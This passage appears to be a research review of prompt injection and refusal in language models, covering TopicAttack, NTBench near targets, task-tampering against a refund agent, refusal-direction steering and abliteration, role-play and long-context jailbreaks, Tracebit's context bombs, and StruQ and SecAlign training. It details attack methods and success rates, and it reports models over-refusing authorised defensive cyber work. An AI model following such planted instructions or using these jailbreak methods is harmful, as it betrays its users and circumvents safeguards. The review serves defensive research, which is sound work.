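Without a defence, the combined attack did almost as well as TopicAttack on GPT-4.1, but TopicAttack's gradual transition made a large difference when there was a defence. It also helped against agents. In 510 cases where the planted text told the agent to take a harmful action, such as transferring money, TopicAttack succeeded 78.63% of the time on undefended GPT-4.1, compared with 55.69% for the best of the other attacks.

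The attack's failure against Llama 3 8B is striking because SecAlign gave almost no protection to the two other small models. *TopicAttack* doesn't explain the difference. The failure means that a smooth transition can't overcome every defence by itself, and that a defender can't assume a training method that works on one version of a model will work on the next.

The transition explains only part of TopicAttack's high success rates. On another set of questions, with Llama 3.1 8B and the user's request repeated, TopicAttack succeeded 72.67% of the time with the reminder and 46.78% without it, compared with 38.33% for the combined attack. Most of TopicAttack's lead here therefore came from the reminder. When four real questions and answers came before the attack, TopicAttack's success rate on GPT-4.1 with the request repeated fell from 61.89% to 34.44%, still above the combined attack's 10.67%.

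The researchers also changed the labels on the invented messages and the position of the planted text, and found that neither explained the gains. A more direct test would use an invented conversation of the same length that stays on an unrelated subject until the injected instruction. If that worked just as well, the cause would be the invented conversation rather than the change of subject. This is plausible, because Ye and colleagues found evidence that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

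### What attention to the planted text can show

*TopicAttack* also looks for an explanation inside the models. A language model processes each token with many attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the information available from token j and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. The researchers averaged the attention on the injected instruction and on the user's original instruction, and divided the first average by the second. The higher this ratio was, the more often an attack succeeded. TopicAttack had the highest ratio with no defence, with SecAlign and with StruQ, another training method. The researchers conclude that shifting attention is the underlying reason for its success.

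The measurements don't establish that attention to a planted instruction causes the hijacking. A high attention weight shows that an attention head took a large share of its information from a token, but the effect on the answer also depends on what that information is and what later layers do with it. A model might attend closely to a suspicious instruction as part of rejecting it. It might also attend more to an instruction because it is already following it, in which case the attention would be a result of the hijacking.

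Another factor could raise both the attention to the injected instruction and the attack's success. TopicAttack adds invented user messages, a reminder about the injected instruction and a long stretch of text after the user's question, and any of these might shift attention whether or not the subject changes gradually. To show that attention is a cause, researchers would have to reduce the attention weights on the injected instruction without changing the text, then check whether the model stops following the instruction. Even if it did, that would show how the instruction takes effect, but not that its relevance drew the extra attention.

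The second measurement in *TopicAttack*, perplexity, relates more directly to abruptness. It measures how surprising a text is to a model, based on the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. The invented conversation lowered the perplexity of the injected instruction, so the transition did make the instruction less surprising. Lower perplexity, too, is only correlated with the attack's success, and the researchers describe it as a possible contributing factor.

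### Wrong answers that are close to the right one

Gong and colleagues test the other kind of relevance, in which the attacker's aim is close to what the user wants. Their benchmark, NTBench, is built on what they call near targets. For a given task they take a legitimate outcome, y_ref, and a measure d of how much another outcome differs from it. They call the set of all incorrect or harmful outcomes D. The near targets are the outcomes in D that lie within some distance ε of the legitimate one:

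T_near = { y : d(y, y_ref) ≤ ε } ∩ D

In the workshop example, y_ref is an announcement that gives the time as 10 a.m. and the place as Room 3, without the organiser's phone number.

| Outcome | Close to y_ref? | In D? | Near target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same details in different words | Yes | No | No |
| An unrelated word instead of an announcement | No | Yes | No |
| An announcement for 11 a.m. | Yes | Yes, it is false | Yes, incorrect |
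| A correct announcement with the phone number | Yes | Yes, the user ruled it out | Yes, harmful |

The attack meant to make the assistant give 11 a.m. as the time succeeds if the assistant does so, even if the rest of the announcement differs from what the attacker had in mind. If the assistant gives the correct time but the wrong room, the attack has failed, because the attacker didn't plant the sentence to cause that error.

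In practice, Gong and colleagues have a language model write the targets, without calculating d or setting a value for ε. They give it the task and the legitimate answer, and ask for targets that keep much of that answer, each with an instruction meant to produce it. Afterwards they used a model to measure how much less likely each target was than the legitimate answer. The median gap was 53 to 74% smaller for the incorrect targets, and 45 to 61% smaller for the harmful ones, than for the ordinary injections they used as a baseline.

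NTBench has separate tracks for incorrect and harmful targets, though some targets would qualify for both. For a question about which substances the adrenal gland produces, the incorrect target leaves out one of the two correct answers, and the harmful one gives a paramedic the wrong hormone. When a user schedules a recurring payment of 50, the incorrect target moves it by a day and the harmful one raises it to 51. Near targets can also be drastic. When a user asks an agent to star, or bookmark, a repository, the harmful target is to delete the repository first.

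### Results for seven models

The language tasks come from ten datasets in PIArena, Geng and colleagues' platform, and cover question answering, extraction, summarisation and code completion. Each attack is one plain instruction at a random point in a document, with no order to ignore earlier instructions. A system message tells the model that text from tools is untrusted. In each track, the attacker gets three attempts per case, all fixed in advance, and the baseline gets three of PIArena's own injections. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked.

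| Model | Baseline | Incorrect targets | Harmful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Injections with near targets succeeded more often than the baseline on every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when the target was incorrect and by 1.7 to 17.3 when it was harmful. A single attempt at an incorrect target worked more often than three attempts at the baseline. The result for Meta-SecAlign-70B is especially important because its developers trained it specifically to resist injections. A buyer who saw only the 3.2% figure would have had little reason to expect the model to fail in more than a third of cases when the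 injections had different aims.

The choice of targets also changes which model looks safest. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the incorrect targets best, while Claude Opus 5 did slightly better on the harmful ones. Small differences like this don't mean much, because the model that judged success agreed with human experts on only 91 to 93% of the runs they checked. The experts also found that about 9% of the incorrect targets and 13% of the harmful ones in the language tasks didn't fit those labels.

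Agents showed the same pattern. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, attacks with incorrect targets succeeded in 7.5 to 32.4% of cases, depending on the model, and baseline attacks in 1.5 to 5.9%. On AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, attacks with incorrect targets succeeded in 16.5 to 43.4% of cases and baseline attacks in 0 to 6.3%. These comparisons somewhat favour the near targets, because an attack whose near target called for a tool counted as successful as soon as the agent made the specified call, while a baseline attack had to change something in the simulated environment.

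The baseline for the language tasks may also have been unusually weak. Geng and colleagues tailored their injections to particular documents, but Gong and colleagues drew three of those injections at random for each case, so most were probably placed in documents they weren't written for. In one example, the injection was meant to send a user who asked about adrenal glands to a login page with "nba" in its address. The tailored injections succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5, while the random draw succeeded in only 0.4% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model and the warning about untrusted text must account for some of that difference. But if the mismatch between injections and documents accounts for much of it, that would be evidence that an injection's relevance to its document matters, even for phishing links and advertisements.

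### Tampering with a decision

An attacker can also change the outcome of a task without giving any instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that settles disputes between buyers and sellers. The user tells it to base refunds on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a false claim that would raise the refund to $1,074.99.

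Planted text like this is an injection if its author has no authority to settle the question it answers. Here, the buyer may submit evidence but has no authority to set the refund. If the user had only asked why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer from the buyer would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that. This definition covers both statements and commands, however they are worded.

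Zhang and colleagues at Amazon built 90 such cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, a bot that maintains an open-source project, and the marketplace. In each case, they kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same and varied only what the planted text misrepresented. They wrote 1,343 attacks of this kind, plus one per case that combined several approaches, and tested them on five models from 2025 and early 2026. The table gives average success rates across the models.

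| What the planted text misrepresents | In the refund case | No defence | Request repeated | DRIFT's isolator | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | An order to refund the higher amount | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy supposedly adds repair costs | 21.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| The consequences | A lower refund would supposedly cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
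| The available options | The system supposedly can't pay less | 19.0% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| The meaning of a record | The recorded sum supposedly excludes repairs | 12.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| The current facts | The authorised refund is supposedly higher | 18.6% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 18.1% |

DRIFT's isolator is a language model that removes instructions from tool output if they conflict with the user's request. In runs with two of the models, it completely removed 78 to 85% of the planted text that set a new goal, but only 26 to 34% of the planted text that misstated a fact or the meaning of a record. Rewriting the attacks to make them harder to detect didn't change this pattern.

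Progent has a language model write rules for which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. It blocked only eight of the 116 harmful calls that the same two models attempted, because the agent needs the refund tool anyway and has to find the refund amount while it works. CaMeL, a design that controls which data may reach which tool, kept the success rate of every kind of attack below 2%, but agents using it completed few ordinary tasks.

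Spotlighting lowered the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%. It also raised the share of runs in which the model GLM-5 accepted a false account of what a record meant, from 7.1% to 18.6%. This increase may have happened because Spotlighting tells a model to treat outside text as data rather than instructions, and a false statement about a record looks like data.

The models also recognised some kinds of manipulation better than others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a planted goal, it pointed out the manipulation 69% of the time, and it did so least often for false facts or false readings of a record. When Claude and GLM-5 resisted, they almost always referred to the source the user had named as authoritative. Few real users would name one, so the attacks might succeed more often in practice. But Zhang and colleagues made sure each task involved the decision the attacker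 wanted to influence, which a real attacker can't count on.

They suggest that defences should check authority directly. A filter could check whether a source is authoritative on a particular question, and the refund tool could accept an amount only from the order record. The same approach would work for the workshop if the assistant took the time from the organiser's calendar and ignored anything about it in the notes. But someone has to decide in advance which source is authoritative on each question, and that becomes hard when the organiser uses the notes to announce a genuine change.

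### Relevance, size and visible harm

These attacks might succeed because the change is small or seems harmless, not because it is relevant. An announcement with the wrong time, for example, is almost the same as a correct one, and nothing about it looks dangerous. NTBench can't rule this out, because a near target is by definition close to the right answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether near targets help an attacker who already has a fixed aim.

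Visible harm does seem to make an attack less likely to succeed. Incorrect targets succeeded more often than harmful ones on all seven models, even though both concern the user's task. Training to refuse harmful requests probably explains part of this gap. The harmful targets were also somewhat further from the legitimate answers, which could explain some of it too.

But harm can't be the whole explanation, because models still followed harmful near targets more often than a baseline that included fairly innocent requests. For code completion, one baseline injection is a request to add a comment promoting a software company, while the harmful near target is to turn off a security check. On this dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol followed none of the baseline injections it received, but it followed at least one harmful near target in 49.5% of cases. A promotional comment is also a small change, as is a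 sentence praising some hardware at the end of a summary. If small size were enough, models should have followed such injections much more often. However, Gong and colleagues don't break down the baseline by size, so this argument rests on a few published examples.

Within each task-tampering case, the outcome the attacker seeks stays the same, so its size and harm can't explain differences in success. For example, a buyer might order a refund of $1,074.99 or misquote the policy to get it. Depending on what the planted text misrepresented, attacks succeeded 12.4% to 21.2% of the time without a defence and 2.4% to 12.1% of the time with the isolator. The way an attacker justifies a change therefore matters independently of the change itself. But all the attacks concern the task in progress, so they can't show that a relevant justification works better than an irrelevant one.

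*TopicAttack* compares an abrupt injection with a gradual one and keeps the injected instruction the same, so its large gains against defended models can't come from a smaller or less harmful request. They could come from the forged conversation or the reminder. The lead is smaller without the reminder, which suggests that the reminder contributes.

A small experiment by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues has a similar problem. They took 40 AgentDojo cases in which none of the attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and had a language model rewrite them as on-topic injections. Seven of the 40 then succeeded. But the rewritten attacks also depended on a condition and changed only the content of an action or answer, and the rewriting could alter the user's task. Any of these differences might have helped the attacks succeed.

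The evidence suggests that relevance itself makes models more likely to follow planted instructions, mainly because small and harmless but irrelevant requests did so badly in NTBench. Nobody has yet isolated this effect. An experiment with the workshop notes could do so by comparing two planted sentences, one asking the model to change "10" to "11" and one asking it to add an unrelated word at the end of the announcement. Both requests leave the rest of the announcement intact and neither looks dangerous, so if models followed the first much more often across many documents, size and visible harm could not explain the difference.

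## How surrounding text weakens or triggers refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on examples in which harmful requests get refusals and ordinary requests get help. The model then generates a refusal as it does any other reply, from the whole context window, not through a separate check. The text around a request can therefore change whether the model refuses it, even if the request stays the same.

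Surrounding text can also make a model refuse a harmless request. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues, used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect a network from intruders. Leading models refused some authorised defensive work because its wording resembled that of an attack.

### What a refusal direction is

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. The refusal direction is the pattern that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting one average from another:

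r = mean(states for harmful requests) − mean(states for harmless requests)

They test it by steering, which means changing the model's internal state h while it runs and leaving the prompt alone. To encourage refusal, they add some of the direction, with α setting the strength:

h ← h + αr

To suppress refusal, they remove whatever part of h lies along the direction, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1:

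h ← h − (h · r̂) r̂

If the model's refusals change, the direction must influence them.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) covers 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing one direction from the models' internal activations stopped them from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later work shows that a single direction can change how often a model refuses but doesn't fully describe how refusal works. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the test, removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. It also found that the model represented the safe requests it needlessly refused much like the ones it answered. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions,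 though steering along any of them raised refusal by a similar amount, including for harmless prompts.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated two directions in a model's internal activations, one for harmfulness from the tokens of the request and one for refusal from the tokens that follow it. Steering Llama 3 along either direction made it refuse harmless instructions, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. But they also built a task in which steering along the two directions had opposite effects, which would not happen if both carried the same information. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, notes that a jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while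 the internal sign of harm remains.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four open models on harmful requests from two standard test sets. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and test set. When a role-play scenario surrounded the same requests, the average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

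The researchers then measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role-play. If r is the difference without role-play and δ is the difference with it, their score is approximately

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. When role-play had overcome the refusal, most of the difference remained at the request in the later layers of three models (scores of 0.75 to 0.80), but little remained at the tokens just before the answer (0.09 to 0.14).

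When the model still refused despite the role-play, the score before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. That is also a large drop, so the models that refused had lost much of the distinction too, and the two outcomes differ in degree.

Steering the models to restore the lost difference just before the answer brought refusal back in up to 100% of cases, which supports a causal link. However, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated and tested these particular changes on the same requests. For three of the four models, the role-play prompts lacked a short system message that the plain prompts had, which may account for some of the fall in refusals. The fourth model, Gemma, had no system message in either condition and showed the same internal pattern.

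The effect of each part of the role-play depended on the others. A part that did little alone could have a large effect alongside other parts, so a developer who tests suspicious phrases one at a time may miss a combination that works.

### Neutral instructions

Role-play gives the model a story in which the harmful answer makes sense, but refusal can also weaken without one. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that models of several types and sizes refused harmful goals less often when researchers added neutral instructions. Developers train models to meet several aims, including following instructions and staying safe, and a model has to favour one when they conflict. A neutral instruction may lead the model to favour following instructions because it adds another one to follow.

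To see what changed internally, the researchers examined Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, and calculated average differences in its activations related to refusal, harm and instructions. The information about harm and instructions in these differences was partly shared and partly separate, depending on the layer. The neutral instructions also seemed to change the pattern of activations associated with refusing.

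Steering gave further evidence of the shift. A vector calculated from prompts without neutral instructions was not enough to restore refusal once those instructions were present. In a simplified picture, this could happen if the instructions rotate the refusal direction by an angle θ. Steering with strength α along the old direction would then move the model's activations only α cos θ along the new one, which is half as far at 60 degrees. Stronger steering could compensate, but it would also move the activations further in directions unrelated to refusal and might degrade the output.

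Vectors related to instructions, not to refusal, brought refusal back. This suggests that the presence of the instructions was suppressing refusal and that the model still had the ability to refuse. Alternatively, these vectors may have made the model refuse almost everything.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran into that problem when they tried something similar. They averaged each model's state with and without a piece of role-play, then shifted the state in the direction from the first average to the second. Refusal of harmful requests generally rose, but for one piece, refusal of the harmless counterparts also rose, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

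The ICML result suggests that developers who test a model with bare harmful requests may overestimate how often it will refuse inside an application, where system prompts are full of neutral instructions on matters such as tone and length. A safeguard that reads or adjusts the refusal direction could also fail if its makers calibrated it without the application's system prompt. However, the evidence about geometry comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

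### Related text or simply more text

If neutral instructions can weaken refusal, the added text doesn't have to be relevant to the harmful request. Relevant text might still weaken refusal more, but two studies from 2025 appear to have conflicting results on this.

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined harmful requests with long, harmless text on the same subject. They used 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and counted an attack as successful only if a classifier judged that the answer fulfilled the harmful goal.

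| Model | Without long text | With long related text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Mistral also refused less often as the text grew longer, but it became worse at carrying out the request. A fall in refusals therefore doesn't always mean an equal rise in harmful answers. Models were more likely to refuse a harmful request when it came after long material, so Shah and colleagues advise developers to put the user's goal there.

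On Llama 3.1 8B, random HTML, the code behind web pages, had a much smaller effect than related text. The paper's hypothesis is that a model pays attention to related text and so has less left for the harmful request. But the HTML differed from the related text in format as well as subject, so prose about an unrelated subject would have been a better control.

By contrast, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the surrounding text mattered more than anything else they varied. They filled the context window of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of text, then asked 50 clearly harmful questions. Harmless questions and answers weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones, and on Llama models meaningless text worked as well or better.

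In many of the tests, attack success rates peaked when the text was fairly short, fell as it grew longer, and rose again near the maximum length. Most tests began with a malicious instruction that told the model how to behave. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the text approached its maximum length.

That opening instruction explains much of the apparent conflict. In most of the tests by Kim and colleagues, the prompt already contained something that pushed the model towards compliance, so the filler only had to weaken its resistance. Shah and colleagues used no such instruction, so the filler had to produce compliance by itself. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because both teams tested Llama 3.1. The teams also used different kinds of meaningless text and measured success differently.

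Text therefore doesn't have to be relevant to weaken refusal, and the evidence that relevance helps comes from one comparison on one small model. Nor does the text have to be long, if a few neutral instructions can have a similar effect. A clearer test would use the same requests throughout and vary the text's length and subject independently, with and without a malicious instruction. For now, a developer whose assistant reads long documents has reason to test its refusals with documents of that length included.

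### When there is nothing to refuse

All these experiments use requests that a model should refuse no matter who makes them. Many injections, like the change to 11 a.m. in the workshop notes, contain nothing a model would normally refuse, so strengthening the refusal direction wouldn't stop them. If it had any effect, the assistant would probably refuse to write the announcement at all.

Some instructions look harmless but have serious consequences. An employee may ask an assistant to find a password in her own files, and a stranger may ask for the same password by email. A model that judges only the content of the request has no basis for treating the two differently.

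Refusal training probably helps when the planted instruction is visibly harmful, which may be one reason models followed NTBench's harmful targets less often than its incorrect ones. But a developer can't infer from a high refusal rate on dangerous requests that a model will resist injection.

Attackers can also plant text to cause a refusal. According to Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), the security company Socket found malicious software packages containing text designed to make models refuse, so that AI tools would stop analysing the packages. The same trick could presumably stop an email assistant from summarising an inbox. The user would lose the service even though the assistant had done nothing forbidden.

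### Forbidden requests as a defence

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, used this technique against attackers. It plants a fake password or key in a customer's cloud account and raises an alarm when anyone reads it. AI agents can leave defenders little time to respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes earlier tests in which the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the alarm gave defenders about eight minutes' lead.

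In July 2026 the company reported that it had put short passages on forbidden subjects inside the decoys, so that an attacker's agent would read one and stop. It calls these passages context bombs. The technique drew wider attention in August, when the security writer Schneier discussed it in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026).

Tracebit built a test account on Amazon's cloud service with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. It gave agents limited access and told them to explore the account and cause as much impact as possible without destroying anything. In some runs, the account also held one decoy secret containing a context bomb. Across 152 runs with five models, agents gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the decoy and 5% of runs with it. They completed at least one of the ten attacks in 91% of runs without the decoy and 15% of runs with it.

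| Model | Outcome | No decoy | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack completed | 80% | 22% |

The most effective subject depended on the model. Passages about dangerous biology stopped the Western models, while Chinese passages about politically sensitive subjects worked best on Chinese models hosted by Chinese providers. Tracebit mostly avoided hacking as a subject because an agent that had reached the decoy was evidently willing to hack.

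The runs without a context bomb had no decoy at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the forbidden passage. Runs with a decoy containing an ordinary fake password would have shown this. A plain decoy is unlikely to explain a fall from 93% to zero, but it might explain part of the smaller changes. Tracebit offers context bombs to its customers, so it has an interest in the result.

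Long contexts made the technique harder to develop. Many passages that triggered a refusal when the model read them alone failed during an attack, after the agent had read tens of thousands of tokens. The company discarded most of its candidates for this reason. Passages that did work tended to keep working because they stayed in the context window. "Once they get that into their context they are going to keep refusing," the company's chief executive told Wired, as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*.

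### Who can make a model refuse

An attacker who runs an agent chooses the model and writes its instructions, but Tracebit could still stop the agent by placing one passage of text where it was likely to look. Anyone who can get text into the context window may therefore be able to trigger a refusal that the model's user doesn't want.

Sometimes the provider's filters stop the attack rather than the model, though. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, published in September, explains that the original passages were meant to set off these filters, which can block a text or end a conversation. In an example from July, DeepSeek's service halted a run with an error message about risky content. The results therefore don't show how often the models' own training would have stopped the attack.

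An attacker can avoid a provider's filters by downloading an open model and running it privately. Schneier expects more attackers to use local models without guardrails. Attackers can also weaken an open model's trained refusals through abliteration, a technique that builds on research into refusal directions and edits the model's weights. Outsiders can't do this to a closed model such as Claude Opus because they don't have access to its weights.

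The July passages failed to stop Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in both its original form and an abliterated version, which had its refusals removed. Since the original also kept going, abliteration can't explain the failure. Tracebit then tried an ordinary injection, a planted instruction telling the agent to halt. It stopped both versions in initial tests, so removing a model's refusals doesn't remove its tendency to follow instructions in what it reads.

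Attackers who use a provider's model can adapt too. A reader of Schneier's blog predicted that they would notice the interrupted runs in their logs and filter out the passages. They would then face the same problem as developers who filter injections, because defenders can keep changing the wording. Context bombs can also stop a company's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing subjects that affect other models but not the ones the company uses, and hiding the passages where an agent doing legitimate work is unlikely to look.

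By October 2026 Tracebit was using the name "context bombs" for decoys that don't depend on refusal. Its *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* tests nine of these decoys on seven models. One decoy draws agents into long, pointless code-breaking. Another is a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys, and some agents treated it as accurate and left those targets alone. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the techniques reduced successful attacks by up to 91% and made each success up to 23 times as expensive. Such decoys could work even on a model that never refuses, because they mislead the agent about the account it is attacking.

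## Meta SecAlign and training models to rank their instructions

Refusal training does little against an injection that asks for something harmless, so researchers since 2024 have also trained models to rank instructions by their source. This training stops most simple injections, but attackers who adapt to it have beaten the leading open models trained this way.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

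In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then tool output.

The model still had to follow lower-level instructions that fit the higher-level ones. If a user asks a car dealer's sales bot to speak Spanish, the bot should comply because the request fits the dealer's instructions. If the user tells it to become a gardening assistant, it should ignore the request, or refuse if it has no other way to continue. The researchers needed training examples of both kinds of request.

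For lower-level instructions that agree with higher-level ones, the researchers had a language model write a request with several parts, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. They put the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer.

When instructions conflict, the model is trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. In one example, the developer asks for a list of the main verbs in a text, and the text contains a command to become a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the verbs in that command.

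To teach a model to resist instructions planted in web pages, OpenAI researchers trained a second model to insert such instructions into search results and rewarded it whenever it misled the first. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. This training treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. OpenAI's later Model Spec is more flexible, since it lets a coding assistant follow a project's README file.

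Wallace and colleagues report that defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model ignored or refused some harmless requests, and the researchers expected more data to fix this.

Later work has added levels to the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level version that treats breaking a top-level rule as a worse error than breaking a low-level one. Ordinary training data probably teaches some of the ranking too. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models nearly always follow the system prompt in recorded conversations, so a new model trained on those conversations learns to do the same. But if an application wrongly gives a stranger's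 text a privileged label, a well-trained model will give that text more weight.

### StruQ's reserved separators

OpenAI kept its training method private. Sizhe Chen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, led the work on three open alternatives, beginning with StruQ. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to an old telephone fraud in which callers could get free calls by whistling a control tone into the handset. Telephone companies stopped it by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

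StruQ tries to stop a language model from following instructions in the data it is given. It reserves special tokens to separate the developer's prompt from the data. A filter then removes anything resembling these separators from the data, so an outsider can't forge one. Finally, the researchers train the model to follow instructions before the separator and ignore those after it. They start from a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, because the usual training teaches a model to follow them wherever they appear.

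The telephone comparison is limited because the prompt and the data still reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In tests on Llama and Mistral models trained with StruQ, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Two automated attacks each succeeded 97% of the time on an undefended Llama model. StruQ reduced the success rate of one to 9% but the other only to 58%, and Chen and colleagues concluded that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

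### SecAlign's preference training

StruQ shows the model an injected input x and the desired answer y_w, and training minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x)

This makes the desired answer more likely but does little to rule out any of the vast number of other answers a language model can give, including the one the attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute StruQ's weakness against automated attacks to this limitation. Their method also shows the model the undesired answer, y_l, and trains it to prefer the desired one, y_w.

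A training example for the workshop announcement could look like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Trusted instruction | Write a public announcement from the notes and leave out private contact details |
| Data with an injection | The notes (10 a.m., Room 3, the organiser's phone number), then a request to name the primary colours |
| Desired answer, y_w | An announcement for 10 a.m. in Room 3, without the phone number |
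| Undesired answer, y_l | Red, yellow and blue |

The method builds its training data automatically, so nobody has to write the injections or judge the answers. It picks two random examples from an ordinary training set and adds the second one's instruction to the first one's data. The first example's answer becomes the preferred response, y_w, and the second's becomes the rejected response, y_l. In about 10% of cases, a false answer to the first task comes before the planted instruction, as in a fake completion attack.

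SecAlign then uses direct preference optimization, a common way of training models on pairs of answers:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The first fraction measures how much more likely the desired answer has become, and the second does the same for the undesired one. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to that difference. Training lowers L by increasing the difference, and the comparison with the frozen copy helps keep the model from changing too much.

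At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and L is about 0.69. If training makes the undesired answer a thousand times less likely and leaves the probability of the desired one unchanged, L falls to about 0.41.

Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with an injection that asked for one fixed word. Without a defense, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral and 97% on Llama. StruQ lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%, with no loss in the general quality of answers.

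The method took a shortcut, however. Ideally, training would find the worst attack A on each example x̂ for the model as it currently stands, then adjust the model to resist it:

min over θ of E[ max over A of L(θ, A(x̂), y) ]

Searching for the strongest attack can take more than half an hour per example, so SecAlign uses simple attacks prepared in advance. Its training therefore doesn't include attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

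### Meta SecAlign

Meta SecAlign applies the method to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, first tried the original SecAlign recipe and found that it made the model far worse at agent tasks. When nobody attacked it, the model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks without the defense and 6.2% with it.

In the training examples, the planted instruction always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. The last instruction in an agent's context window is often the user's request. When one user asked a version with this fault to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

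The researchers put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and had the original Llama model write both answers for each pair. SecAlign had used answers from an older model, so some of its training went into imitating that model's style. The model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks with both changes, but only 15.5% with either one alone.

This is better than the undefended model, but the improvement seems specific to Llama 3.3. That model often failed to issue a usable tool call or kept repeating one, and the training happened to fix these problems. On four other models, from 4 to 109 billion parameters, security improved similarly, but the ability to complete ordinary tasks usually fell slightly.

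Meta released the 70-billion-parameter model and a smaller one for commercial use. Across eight tests of usefulness, the large model never scored more than 2.7 percentage points below the original. The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded, with two commercial models for reference.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
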